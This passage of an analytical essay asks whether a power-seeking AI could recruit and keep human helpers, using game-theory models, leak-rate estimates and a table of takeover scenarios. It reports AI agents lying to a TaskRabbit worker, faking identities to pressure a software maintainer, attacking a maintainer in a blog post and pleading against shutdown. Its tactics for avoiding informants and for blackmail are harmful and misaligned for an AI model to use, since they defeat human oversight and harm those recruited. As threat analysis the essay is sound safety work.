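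The AI could raise the fee to $100,000, which would lower the threshold to one quarter. But a very generous fee suggests that the job is more dangerous than it looks, and if the man then puts the chance of the loss at 10%, the threshold returns to one half. Paying half of the original fee in advance works better. That $25,000 covers his expected loss, so any chance of getting the rest puts him ahead on average.

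The third offer is good treatment after the takeover, which Karnofsky lists among an AI's "genuine promises". It is the weakest of the three, and an economic model of dictators shows why. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, imagines leaders who promise their captains an income in return for fighting. Once a leader has won, he would rather keep the money. He pays only because new challengers will turn up and he will need his captains again. In the model, ruling is worth

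V = (R − ny) / (δ + λ − λp)

to a leader with revenue R who pays n captains an income of y each. Here δ is the rate at which he discounts the future, λ is how often challengers arrive, and p is his chance of beating one. Paying captains makes the top of the fraction smaller, but it also makes the bottom smaller, because a leader with more captains is likelier to win.

An AI that had won for good would face no more challengers. In a model of rulers and the captains who fight for them, a ruler in that position does best by paying the captains nothing. Captains who foresee this won't fight for him in the first place.

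Myerson's leaders can make their promises credible by gathering their captains in a court, because if a leader cheats one captain, the others hear of it and stop supporting him. A secretive AI that hires people through separate chats is in the opposite position, since its recruits talk only to it. It could make its promises more credible by letting its recruits know one another, but then one informer could expose them all.

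Promising a bigger reward doesn't help much. A reward worth $50 million would justify the man's risk even if he saw only a 0.05% chance of getting it, but any fraudster can promise the same. He should also ask what difference his help would make. He has no reason to take risks for an AI that intends to treat everyone well, and an AI that intends to discard humanity has little reason to make an exception for him.

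An AI's promise to a recruit is more credible if the AI will keep needing people for years, or if it expects rival AIs to challenge it. The promise is also more credible if keeping its word is part of the AI's character. A recruit may believe the AI has that character, but she can't check by talking to it, since an AI without that character would say the same things.

### Advance payment, small trades and other remedies

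Criminals who approach strangers online already know they need to offer something up front. In *'You'll never need to work again'* (2025), the BBC's cyber correspondent Joe Tidy describes a message from somebody called Syndicate, who offered him 15% of any ransom if he let a gang into his work computer. According to NDTV, the gang later raised its offer to 25% and proposed an upfront "trust payment" of half a bitcoin, about $55,000. It also sent him a link to its dark web site to show who it was. Tidy had consulted his editors and was only playing along. His case shows that offering a large deposit doesn't guarantee that the target will keep quiet, though one badly chosen target doesn't show that such offers usually fail.

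Advance payment works almost as well when the client is anonymous, because the recruit doesn't need to know where the cryptocurrency came from once he has it. Anonymity may even help him, if it means the client can't find him when he keeps the money without doing the work. But an advance reassures him only about the part of the reward he has already received. In Myerson's model, a secretive leader can win a new captain's confidence by paying him y/λ in advance, which is the captain's income for the average time between two challenges. The rarer the challenges, the larger this advance has to be. An AI that expected to win permanently, and so face no further challenges, would have to pay the whole reward before the takeover.

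Schelling suggests splitting a large bargain into small ones. Two people may each be willing to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does too, but each may fear that the other will back out. If they take turns giving small sums, neither ever risks more than one instalment. An AI could likewise divide the $50,000 job into ten errands at $5,000 each. If each errand carries a tenth of the risk, the man still needs to believe each time that he is more likely than not to be paid, but after four prompt payments he has some reason to believe it.

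*Insights from ‘The Strategy of Conflict’* points out that somebody who has kept four promises has given evidence about the fifth, while somebody whose four threats succeeded has never had to carry one out, and so hasn't shown that they would. A coerced helper is in an even worse position, because she also has to believe that the blackmail will stop if she obeys.

An anonymous client can build a reputation under an invented name, but has reason to protect it only while future business is worth more than cheating now. When a large fee falls due, the client can abandon the name. If the client is an AI seeking power, the recruit can expect this to happen roughly when the AI stops needing people. The recruit's earlier errands all take place before then, so they provide little evidence of how the AI will behave afterward.

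An AI could also give the recruit a sample to test, like the immediate benefits that Shulman's AI offers to governments. The AI's anonymity hardly matters here, since a good trading strategy works whoever devised it. A successful test shows that the AI can deliver, which may be what a government or an investor doubts most. It doesn't show that the AI will deliver the rest, and recruits can't test in advance what it promises them for after the takeover.

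A third party could hold the $50,000 and release it when the job is done. The recruit then has to trust the third party, who may have a reputation to lose and may not need to know who the client is. Confirming that the recruit has done the job can be harder. In Schelling's example, a politician who buys a vote in a secret ballot can't see how the voter voted, so he may have to pay only if he wins the election. A broker can confirm that a set of photographs arrived, but to judge an illegal job he has to learn something about it, which makes him one more person who might inform. The broker also couldn't guarantee anything after a takeover, when the AI would control both him and the bank.

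### Mutual blackmail

Schelling's prisoner has one way to convince the kidnapper that he won't talk, which is to confess to a crime or commit one in front of him. The kidnapper can then expose him if he talks. Gambetta and Przepiorka (2019), in *Sharing Compromising Information as a Cooperative Strategy*, treat such a secret as a kind of hostage. If each partner holds one about the other, neither can safely betray the other, and the police would carry out the punishment so the partners wouldn't have to.

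Gambetta and Przepiorka tested the idea on 186 students in Bologna. In their game, two players could stay out of a joint venture and get €4.50 each. If both joined, chance decided which of them divided the proceeds. That player could share, so that both got €6.50, or take €8.50 and leave the other €1 poorer. The researchers labelled players who had chosen to cheat at least three times in the first eight rounds "hawks" and the rest "doves". In a later version, players could reveal their labels, and a partner could pay 50 cents to fine a revealed hawk €4. Hawks who revealed themselves to each other cooperated about as often as doves did. But most hawks hid their label, and fewer revealed it when the fine existed.

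Real gangs seem to use the method more readily. Campana and Federico Varese analysed police wiretaps of a Camorra group near Naples and a Russian group in Rome. Members who shared knowledge of violent acts had more contact and worked together more, even on nonviolent tasks such as money laundering, and this bond was stronger than kinship. Some of these men may have committed violence together because they already trusted each other.

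The first illegal errand would give an AI such a secret about a recruit, but the recruit would usually have much less on the AI. Gambetta and Przepiorka note that the method is useless with partners whom the law can't punish, and an AI can't go to prison. People can switch it off, though, if they know where it runs. A burglar hired by an anonymous client wouldn't know whom to report, but an engineer who helps her own company's AI could have it shut down by reporting it. She and the AI can therefore threaten each other, at least until it has copies elsewhere.

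The authorities can weaken these bonds by offering leniency to whoever informs first. A takeover would destroy the bonds, because mutual blackmail depends on somebody who can punish both sides, and afterward there would be nobody to report to.

### How many recruits before somebody informs?

Even if people believe an AI's offer, the AI risks being reported. Suppose each recruit has an independent 3% chance of informing. With 20 recruits, the chance that at least one informs is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. With 100 recruits, it is about 95%. As with Yudkowsky's errand, people who turn the offer down can inform too, so an AI that had to approach 200 people to get 20 recruits would almost certainly be reported.

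The 3% is only an assumption, and a well-known estimate for people inside institutions is far lower. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) asked whether thousands of people could keep a secret such as a faked Moon landing. He used three real secrets that came out: mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA), unsound forensic work at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left men with syphilis untreated. He estimated a leak rate for each from the number of people who might have known and the years until exposure, assuming that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by then. This gave about 4 leaks per million people per year for the NSA case (30,000 staff, six years) and about 245 for the FBI case (500 people, six years).

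Grimes's formula for the chance that a secret is exposed within *t* years is 1 − exp(−*t*[1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*]), where *N* is the number of people who know it and *p* is each person's yearly chance of leaking it. At the lowest leak rate, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with only a 5% chance of exposure. Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn’t Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* complained of a basic mathematical error. In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) later replaced the equation for groups whose size changes, but his conclusions for groups of constant size stayed the same. The formula still gives odd results for very large groups because the part in square brackets can't exceed 1. Even a secret shared by everyone on Earth would have a 37% chance of lasting a year.

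In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail*, Hagen (2022) objects that Grimes used only secrets that came out. Nobody can count the ones that didn't, so the true leak rate may be lower. But Hagen also objects that Grimes counted whole staffs when few of them knew the secret, and this error makes the estimate too low, as Grimes intended. If only 300 people at the NSA knew about the surveillance, the agency's leak rate would be a hundred times higher, at about 0.04% a year, which is still far below 3%.

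Hagen's most useful objection for judging takeover scenarios is that a leak often changes nothing. In 2006 a technician at the telephone company AT&T alleged that it was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data, and little happened. Edward Snowden succeeded seven years later because he had proof. A man who tells the police that an anonymous stranger offered him money for photographs has very little. Anonymity therefore reduces the threat that such reports pose to the AI, although it also makes the AI's offers harder to believe. If the police act on only one report in ten, a recruit with a 3% chance of informing has a 0.3% chance of exposing the AI.

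| Chance per recruit | 20 recruits | 100 recruits | 1,000 recruits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 46% | 95% | Almost certain |
| 0.3% | 6% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.0245% (Grimes's highest estimate, over one year) | 0.5% | 2.4% | 22% |
| 0.0004% (Grimes's lowest estimate, over one year) | 0.008% | 0.04% | 0.4% |

So with 100 recruits, the chance of exposure can range from negligible to 95%. The higher rates seem more realistic for strangers who know they are doing something wrong. NSA staff had passed security checks, had careers to protect and risked prosecution if they talked. A stranger who has just received an odd offer has almost nothing to lose by reporting it, though he has more to lose once he has taken the money and done the first job.

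Uncertainty about the reporting rate also affects the AI's risk. Suppose its request is equally likely to be one that nobody ever reports or one that 6% of people report. The average rate is still 3%, but the chance that at least one of 100 recruits informs falls from 95% to about 50%. An AI that tried its request on a few people first could learn which kind of request it was making.

Each unwitting helper adds less to the risk of exposure because they see less to report. Grimes says that only people who know of a deception should count in the calculation. If a clerk at a front company has a 0.01% chance of noticing something and reporting it, the chance that at least one of a thousand such clerks informs is about 10%, compared with about 14% for five knowing helpers at 3% each. But the clerks' suspicions may not stay independent. If a newspaper reported that an AI was secretly running a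 logistics firm, every clerk who had never met their manager would have a reason to be suspicious.

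## Which scenarios treat trust as a real constraint?

A takeover scenario treats trust as a real constraint if somebody's doubts could stop the AI or force it to do something it would rather avoid. Five questions help identify these scenarios. Does anyone the AI wants to use refuse to help? Does anyone inform on it? Does a recruit ask for proof? Does the AI give anything up to be believed? Does it change its plan because people mistrust it, or would mistrust it if they knew more?

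In the table, "no" means only that the author doesn't show this happening. Entries a reader could dispute include a reason.

| Scenario | Refusal | Informing | Request for proof | Cost to the AI | Changed plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's errand (2008 and 2022) | No | No | No | A fee at most | No |
| Bostrom's four phases | No | No | No | Partly: it acts friendly while it is weak | Yes: it prepares in secret |
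| Tegmark's breakout | No | No | No: the likeness of his wife is enough | No | Yes: it needs a ruse |
| Gwern's Clippy | Yes | No: it discredits researchers first | Yes: a cloud company wants a call | No: faking a face is cheap | Partly: it attacks people who might expose it |
| The Friendlyface story | Yes | Yes | No | Partly: long, useful service | No: the warnings fail anyway |
| Karnofsky's argument on Cold Takes | No | No | No | Partly: inventions and advice on making money | Yes: the AIs hide behind human owners |
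| Clymer's story | Yes, but late | Yes, but no recruit does | Yes | Yes: protection before the attack | Yes |
| The Sable story | No | Partly: one man, after his arrest | No | Partly: it hides its ability | Yes: it works through many small helpers |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Partly: four of ten committee members | Yes | Partly: the AI supplies the evidence | Yes: years of waiting | Yes: it avoids an open coup |
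| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes: the plan fails |
| Rogue Replication Timeline | No | No: a cloud company sells the AI instead | No | Partly: many copies share their earnings | Partly: they evade identity checks |
| *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* | Yes | Yes | Partly: governments start with minor tasks | Partly: an off switch that costs it little | Yes: it settles for a deal |

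"Yes" is most common in the last column because nearly every AI here hides its goals so that people won't shut it down. This secrecy accounts for what the AI's owners would do, but not for whether a stranger would rent the warehouse.

### Who refuses and who informs

Most of the refusals in the recent stories come from people with power. In the AI Futures Project scenario where Agent-4 writes to political leaders in several dozen countries, the United States bids against it. The US government sets aside 15% of the country's AI computing power for governments that turn Agent-4 down and let inspectors search their data centres for it. It also offers its closest allies votes on some major decisions about AI. Just over a dozen countries end up hosting Agent-4, so probably fewer than half of those it approached accept. This is the only one of these scenarios in which recruits can compare the AI's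 offer with a rival one.

Clymer and the AI Futures Project never show a courier, a landlord or a laboratory worker turning an AI down.

The informers also come from a narrow group, mostly the staff of the companies that build the AIs. In Clymer's story, a whistleblower at OpenEye prompts a headline about an uncontrollable, godlike AI in late 2025, and some readers take it for a conspiracy theory. Later a rival company's AI, Claudius, accuses U3 of being misaligned. Officials ignore the accusation because companies that have fallen behind have an incentive to call the leading company reckless.

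Informing has greater consequences in *AI 2027*. After the leak, Congress issues subpoenas, European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The government, already nervous, sets up the committee that could stop Agent-4, although the committee makes the wrong choice in the race ending.

None of these informers is a person an AI tried to recruit. Sable's virologist comes closest, but he blames his AI only after the police have arrested him. The only target that promptly reports an approach, as a suspicious citizen might, is the American AI Elara-3. When Agent-4 and its Chinese partner secretly contact Elara-3 to propose dividing up space, it tells the White House everything.

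### What a recruit can check

A fifth of humanity is dead by the time U3 makes its offer to heads of state, and half will be dead within two weeks. Some governments refuse on principle or because they don't trust an AI that is killing their people. The United States and China ignore the offer. Russian officials test U3's samples of vaccines and crops, find that they work, and surrender.

The test shows that U3 can save people who are dying now, but not what U3 will do once it no longer needs Russia. A government in that position may not be able to think that far ahead. U3 doesn't rely on Russia's word either. Its soldiers fasten an explosive around the president's neck, under his shirt, and Russia gets no comparable leverage over U3. Accepting also leads to American and Chinese nuclear strikes on Russian cities.

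People in *AI 2027* make similar checks and learn similarly little. Before OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public, it has a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) showing that Agent-5 would always refuse malicious requests. A note says that this safety case is true, but it doesn't cover the plans Agent-5 makes for itself. The following year, the United States and China agree to replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, on the principle of "trust, but verify". International monitors can watch the Americans change over their chips, but they can't tell that Consensus-1 will serve the two AIs that designed it.

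The slowdown ending has the best test in any of these scenarios. The committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and OpenBrain cuts the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to communicate. Researchers then take frozen copies from one week ago, two weeks ago and so on, isolate them, and ask each one the same questions about its research. The copies all claim that the work is too complicated for humans, but when pressed on details they contradict one another, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down.

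Detectives question suspects separately for the same reason. Doing this with an AI requires control of its copies, so a company can do it but a burglar hired by an anonymous client cannot.

The AIs in these stories go to more trouble to convince one another than to convince people. OpenEye stages fake rebellions to check that copies of U3 will report a disloyal one, so U3 has to persuade the copies that its own rebellion is not a test. It does this by mentioning facts about the internet that no human would guess. Agent-4 and the Chinese model Deep-1 merge hundreds of thousands of their copies into one interdependent group so that neither can cheat. In another case, two AIs each build their own goals into Consensus-1, the system that will replace them both. These scenarios treat a promise between AIs as needing something to back it, but they rarely apply this to the human helpers, who mostly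 get wages or a reassuring story.

### Watching recruits instead of trusting them

In Clymer's story, U3 records everything its recruits do and say once they reach its bases, and anyone who whispers about rebellion disappears by the next morning. This solves half of the trust problem, since U3 doesn't have to trust the recruits. But the recruits still have to decide to come, and they do so apprehensively, as the economy collapses around them.

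The scenario is weakest in the period before the recruits arrive. Sending them vaccines and protective suits in advance is a good way to earn their trust, because they receive something valuable before they do any work. It also gives them evidence before the attack, while the police can still respond. A cult leader who received an unexplained protective suit might show it to his followers or boast about it online, but nobody in the story does either.

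It is harder to explain why the laboratory workers, who think they are seeking a cure for Alzheimer's disease, tell nobody about the dead animal. Animals do die in drug research, and young employees at an exciting start-up may not want to look foolish. But their laboratories meet the highest containment standard, which is meant for the most dangerous germs and isn't normally needed for Alzheimer's research. U3 gets video from their headsets while they work, but the story mentions no surveillance after they go home.

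Clymer does consider the risk of informants elsewhere in the scenario. U3 is careful for its first months because a whistleblower at OpenEye could alert the world and stop U3's expansion. Even after taking over the company's computers, it prepares false evidence that an outside hacker corrupted it, so that if anyone notices, it can admit guilt and offer to help. But it prepares no cover story for the laboratories, where one worried employee could expose the weapon.

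The Sable story offers less to compare. According to SuperSummary, deaths from the disease leave gaps in the workforce that remove all resistance to automation. This implies that people had been resisting, but the summary describes no individual who did. Sable does limit itself to avoid suspicion. During its first long run on mathematical problems, it proves several modest theorems but deliberately avoids the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem.

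### Five ways to avoid the problem

The most common way to solve the problem of credible promises is to keep the helper unwitting. A builder in one of *AI 2027*'s economic zones doesn't need to believe any promise about life after the takeover, because he doesn't know there will be one. But the AI has to keep the job looking ordinary for as long as it lasts. That is easy in the zones, where the government has announced that it is building factories and weapons and the builders can see that it is. It is much harder in Clymer's laboratories, where the work itself contradicts the explanation.

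An AI that hides behind a front company doesn't have to win its employees' trust, because they trust the company. But the company still has to persuade a bank to open an account, suppliers to sell it specialised equipment, and inspectors to leave it alone, and all of these people are partly employed to be suspicious. U3 deals with the inspectors by choosing poorly regulated countries, and Clymer doesn't mention the banks or suppliers.

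Potential helpers can become more suspicious over time. In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that governments could require laboratories that make DNA to check that they are not producing anything known to be dangerous. The rule would apply to front companies as well as honest ones. U3's talkative chief executive also becomes less convincing as more people learn that a face on a video call may be synthetic. The company could hire a real director to attend meetings, but U3 would then have to fool him.

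In some scenarios, the AI recruits criminals or desperate people. A smuggler is less likely than a clerk to call the police, and a struggling government is easier to persuade than a secure one. But a smuggler may also sell what he knows to the highest bidder. Agent-4's method is cleverer because it creates the desperation itself, by helping criminals and then offering governments relief from crime. Agent-4 quickly finds governments to host it this way, though a desperate government might also accept a better offer from Washington.

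Threats also depend on a promise, because the victim has to believe that obeying will keep her safe. They also give her a strong reason to want the AI caught. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 blackmails people only when it is sure that nobody will find out, so it can't do much of its recruiting that way. In Clymer's story, threats work on a large scale only because police and armies can no longer protect the victims.

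The remaining way is to delay open recruitment until the AI has nearly won, when people can see for themselves that joining it is safer than opposing it. Their trust is then not much of a problem, but the AI has to rely on unwitting helpers until that point. Clymer's plot uses this method, so it depends heavily on the laboratory workers' silence.

### How each scenario fares

Yudkowsky's errand leaves out trust, though he only meant it to show that an AI without hands could still act. He still thinks a superintelligence might need very few people. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*, from the same book's website, he and Soares suggest that a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory might be all it needs. It could get help by paying, blackmailing, tricking "or even just asking", much as crime bosses have run their organizations from prison. The comparison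 overstates the AI's position, because a jailed boss has followers who knew him before his arrest and the means to punish anyone who disobeys, and an AI contacting strangers has neither.

Bostrom and Karnofsky treat discovery as a serious obstacle and recruitment as a minor one. Read charitably, both describe what a capable system could do and leave the details open. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky expects some warning signs, including isolated AIs that misbehave and get caught. He doubts people would react in time, because human revolts also turn very quickly from quiet to open fighting. But revolutionaries usually recruit people who share their grievance, and the landlord in Karnofsky's scenario doesn't share the AIs' grievance.

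Of the early stories, the Friendlyface story treats trust most seriously. People turn informant or refuse to help, but they lose because the public likes the product, which takes no superhuman persuasion. Tegmark pays close attention to one guard's loyalty and finds a believable way to break it, which is enough for a scene about whether the AI can get out. Gwern admits that people will resist Clippy but gives it a quick way to overcome them each time. This suits a story about speed but leaves little room for anyone's doubts to matter.

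In *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible course of events for the Sable story, when they could have let Sable jump almost straight from its first long run to superintelligence. They also wanted to convey how many options an escaped AI would have. On this reading, trust constrains any one method in the story but not the overall plan. That may be right, but a list of possible recruits doesn't show how many would agree to help or how many would report the offer.

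Clymer's story treats trust as a constraint on the company at the beginning and on governments at the end, but hardly at all in between. To his credit, he writes that he was a 22-year-old programmer inventing plans for a superintelligence, and that his guesses are "probably wildly off". He also refused to finish the story with an unexplained stroke of genius, which he calls a "superintelligence of the gaps". Yet he asks readers who think the experiments would take too long, or that governments would respond differently, to remember how much cleverer than him the AI would be. This brings back the kind of explanation he had just rejected. It is also a weak explanation for the laboratory workers' silence, which depends on what they notice and whom they tell. U3's intelligence affects that only if U3 acts to influence it.

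The race ending of *AI 2027* treats trust as a real constraint on Agent-4 and Agent-5, and shows them overcoming it by being useful. Agent-5 could attempt a coup in late 2027 but holds off because people could still shut it down. According to a note in the scenario, it cares more about reliability than speed, and its goals are so distant that it would lose almost nothing in the long run by waiting a few years. On a favourable reading, the story has no suspicious courier because the AIs don't need couriers. Bribing insiders would also be risky, since officials wiretap OpenBrain's employees and catch the last Chinese spy there.

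In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, mistrust defeats the AI outright, though the AI may give up too easily. In a comment published with AI Futures Project's later scenario, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, admits it is a flaw that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when people decide to shut it down. He thinks it would probably resist, perhaps by escaping. The ending is still useful because it shows what informing and proof could achieve while people control the machines.

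Anestrand's Rogue Replication Timeline gives the cloud company a good financial reason to stay silent, though it never shows a recruit hesitating. That short episode explains why a suspicious person might not speak up better than the laboratories in Clymer's scenario do. The timeline says little about most of its other recruits, perhaps because it follows a whole population of AIs rather than one plot.

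*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* comes closest to making trust a constraint throughout. It assumes that AIs are more persuasive and manipulative than in *AI 2027*, yet many governments still turn Agent-4 down, and those that accept give it minor tasks first. Agent-4 offers them an off switch, but it would lose little if one host shut it down, because it has spread copies around the world and knows how to stop anyone from changing its goals. The hosts can check what it does on their computers but not what it agrees with other AIs. It bargains away their interests in the secret deal over space, and the authoritarian governments among them fall in the decades that follow, realising too late that it has betrayed them.

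## What has happened when AI systems tried to enlist people?

AI systems have already tried to enlist people, who have refused, asked awkward questions and sometimes done what the AI wanted. Most of the known attempts took place in 2026, and in most of them the AI asked for something small, such as a photograph, a donation or approval of some code. In nearly every case, a person had given the AI a task, and the AI asked other people to help finish it.

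### Paid tasks

The best-known case dates from before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center, whose testing team later became METR, examine whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself. In one test, GPT-4 had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep automated programs out, so it messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether the client was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

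The researchers did more than most retellings mention. They set the task, suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website, because GPT-4 couldn't use a browser. When they prompted it to reason out loud, it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot. But GPT-4 invented the excuse itself. The worker asked who the client was, as a careful recruit should, then accepted an answer that nobody could check, which was sensible for a few minutes' work on a puzzle.

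An AI agent no longer needs a researcher to operate the website. On RentAHuman, a marketplace launched in February 2026, agents can search for people, book them and pay them in cryptocurrency. Its early numbers were unreliable. Wilkins reported in *New Site Lets AI Rent Human Bodies* that two days after the launch the site claimed more than 73,000 people for hire, but he could see only 83 profiles. Gizmodo's *Rent-a-Human Site Lets AI Agents Hire an IRL Set of Opposable Thumbs* counted about 70 connected agents and found one person who said he had done a job and been paid. He was the head of a start-up, and the job was a quick check of some software files.

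Some of the first tasks were advertising. The most popular was to hold up a sign promoting an AI company, but it was a contest that paid only the best three entries. Gizmodo doubted that agents had thought of such tasks by themselves. Another task offered $40 for collecting a parcel from a post office in San Francisco. Thirty people applied, but two days later nobody had collected it. The site evidently had enough people willing to do the errand, and the delay came from whoever was hiring.

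Semafor reported a better example of an agent using the site. An agent helping to run a convention noticed that the beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more. The organisers had presumably asked it to manage supplies, but nobody seems to have told it to hire anyone.

The most detailed evidence about the site comes from Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*. On 20 February they downloaded all 303 publicly visible tasks, which covered about two weeks. One task can take hundreds of workers, and the 303 tasks offered 12,049 places in total. The homepage listed the same figure as "total bounties", so the 11,000 job ads that Semafor mentioned were probably a count of places too.

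Of the 303 tasks, 99 (32.7%) came through channels built for software, not the ordinary website. People can use those channels too, so an AI may not have decided to post these tasks. Some accounts do look automated, though. The busiest one posted 20 tasks with a typical gap of 28 seconds, and another system asked workers to phone a public library and fed their answers straight back into a program. The true share of automated tasks could be higher than a third, because software can also operate the ordinary website.

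The workers had signed up specifically to work for AI agents, but they had no reliable way to tell whether they were doing so. The site labelled the poster as human on 300 of the 303 tasks, including every task that came through the software channels.

Mehta and Deshkumar also looked for abuse, and each of them labelled the tasks separately before they compared results. They found six kinds.

| Kind of abuse | Tasks | Median pay per worker |
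|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance and checking facts on the ground | 12 | $10 |
| Creating accounts for fraud | 8 | $13 |
| Manipulating social media | 5 | $1 |
| Fraud with referral bonuses | 5 | $4 |
| Standing in for another person | 4 | $60 an hour |
| Help with getting past login checks | 1 | $60 |

Most of the abusive tasks paid less than $25 per worker, the median across all tasks, including honest ones. Many of the people who set these tasks were probably ordinary fraudsters. The most explicit impersonation task was to attend job interviews and daily meetings under another person's name, and the worker was asked to be discreet. Anyone who took that job would know it was dishonest. Another worker photographed a glacier for $10 at the request of an account called "Claude". That request may have been harmless, and the worker had no reason to think otherwise.

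That photographer closely resembles the man who photographs a back entrance for an AI agent, and the study makes such unwitting helpers plausible. It offers less support for Yudkowsky's stranger with the parcels, because about 92% of the tasks could be done remotely, even though the site advertises human bodies. Many of the abusive tasks were also crude. Seven simple screening rules would have caught every task the researchers had labelled as a security concern, and wrongly flagged only one harmless task. That result overstates how well the rules would work on new tasks, because the researchers wrote them after labelling the same 303 tasks. An AI with something to hide would also word its requests more carefully.

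People on the site also seem to ask for little assurance when the job is small. The site holds payments in escrow, but this protects workers only after the client has formally accepted their application. One of the researchers applied for a task that involved following an Instagram page, followed the page and sent a screenshot as proof. The client never accepted the application and never paid. Of the 37 tasks marked as completed, 35 had no accepted workers. Some clients may have collected free work this way, while others may have closed tasks they no longer needed. Mehta and Deshkumar counted tens of thousands of applications, but fewer than 3% of the available places were filled. Applicants were risking only a few minutes on a client who might cheat them, so their behavior is weak evidence of what assurance they would want before risking prison.

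### Pressure and false identities

In July 2026, AI agents tried to manipulate people whom nobody had asked them to contact. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had run a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models. It had switched off the filters that normally block misuse and left the agents connected to the internet so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

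In the worst incident, an agent tried to slip malicious code into free software that the public uses. It needed approval from a maintainer, one of the volunteers who decide which changes go into the project. The agent researched the maintainers and created several fake identities to pressure one of them. According to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*, one of these accounts claimed to have examined the code and found it clean, and another thanked it for the independent review. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment made for handling dangerous programs.

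AISI had set the challenge but had not told the agent to deceive anyone or to leave people alone, the latter because it hadn't thought this necessary. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge by the intended route. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, because the agent did similar things in other runs where it had everything it needed. AISI also can't tell when the agent understood that the people were real.

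The agent never admitted to being an AI, so if the maintainer had given in, he or she would have been an unwitting helper. The maintainer was difficult to fool because checking strangers' code is a large part of the job. A bank's compliance officer has similar practice with new customers, but a courier or a landlord has far less. AISI warns that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on people being alert.

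The agents had more success recruiting one another. One left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the challenge, along with instructions for using its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. Agents working on the same challenge have an obvious reason to help each other, so this is only weak support for Karnofsky's premise that AIs everywhere would cooperate. But the later agents needed no persuasion, while the human maintainer would have needed a great deal.

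Five months earlier, an agent had offered code to another maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, who helps look after matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. According to Willison (2026), an account called crabby-rathbun submitted a small improvement that an AI had clearly written. Shambaugh knew this and turned it down, because the project requires a human to take part in new contributions and had set this job aside for beginners. The agent then published a blog post that attacked him for prejudice.

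The attack didn't get the code accepted. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the project later decided the improvement wasn't worth making, whoever submitted it. But the attack won the agent some sympathy: about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with it, mostly where people had linked to the agent's post rather than to his own account or the original discussion. These commenters weren't a representative sample, and agreeing with an AI in a comment required little of them, but some took its side against a named person after reading one article.

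The agent's operator, who later came forward anonymously, had told it to find and fix errors in scientific software and to blog about the work, and usually answered its questions with a few words such as "you respond, dont ask me". A file describing the agent's personality included an instruction not to back down when it was right. The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI.

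He responded by posting about it publicly, which drew press coverage. The agent apologised, and its operator eventually came forward. Blackmail differs from a public insult because the blackmailer still has something to withhold, but an AI that blackmailed people would risk each of them going public, and even one disclosure would make secrecy hard to keep.

In a May 2026 video recommended by Status-Q's *Hannah Fry tries an AI agent* (2026), the mathematician Hannah Fry tried out an AI agent that she and the software engineer Brendan Maginnis had built. The agent named itself Cass, and they gave it e-mail, social media accounts and a payment card. Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026) describes what Cass did in about two weeks. When asked to report a pothole, Cass complained to the council and then, without instructions, wrote to Fry's member of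 parliament and signed the letter with her name. It also set up an online shop that sold novelty mugs.

Fry's team then told Cass that they would switch it off and erase its memory if it hadn't sold a mug by nine the next morning. Cass sent out many messages, approached the Science Museum in London, and wrote to a newspaper's technology editor, explaining that it was an AI and would be switched off at nine. It sold nothing. Carlsmith expected power-seeking AIs to appeal to people's moral concern for them, and Cass made roughly that appeal to an editor who knew it was an AI. One unanswered plea on behalf of a mug shop is poor evidence of how a more capable AI would do with a more serious request.

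The team also showed that a person can deceive the AI. Fry joined the group chat as "George", an engineer whom Cass was not supposed to trust with anything sensitive. George claimed that Cass was about to lose its memory and could get it back only by disclosing everything. Cass handed over its passwords and then posted them on a public website. The usual concern in takeover scenarios is what a suspicious recruit might tell the police. A recruit who could trick the AI as Fry did could bring them much better evidence, although a scheming AI would presumably be harder to fool than Cass.

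### Persuasion and attachment

The most careful evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study of nearly 7,000 people that Jack Clark reported in his newsletter. Participants discussed a question of British policy by text with either a human or an AI, without being told which, and the researchers measured how far their agreement moved on a 100-point scale. The researchers gave the AI its task and told it to rely on information.

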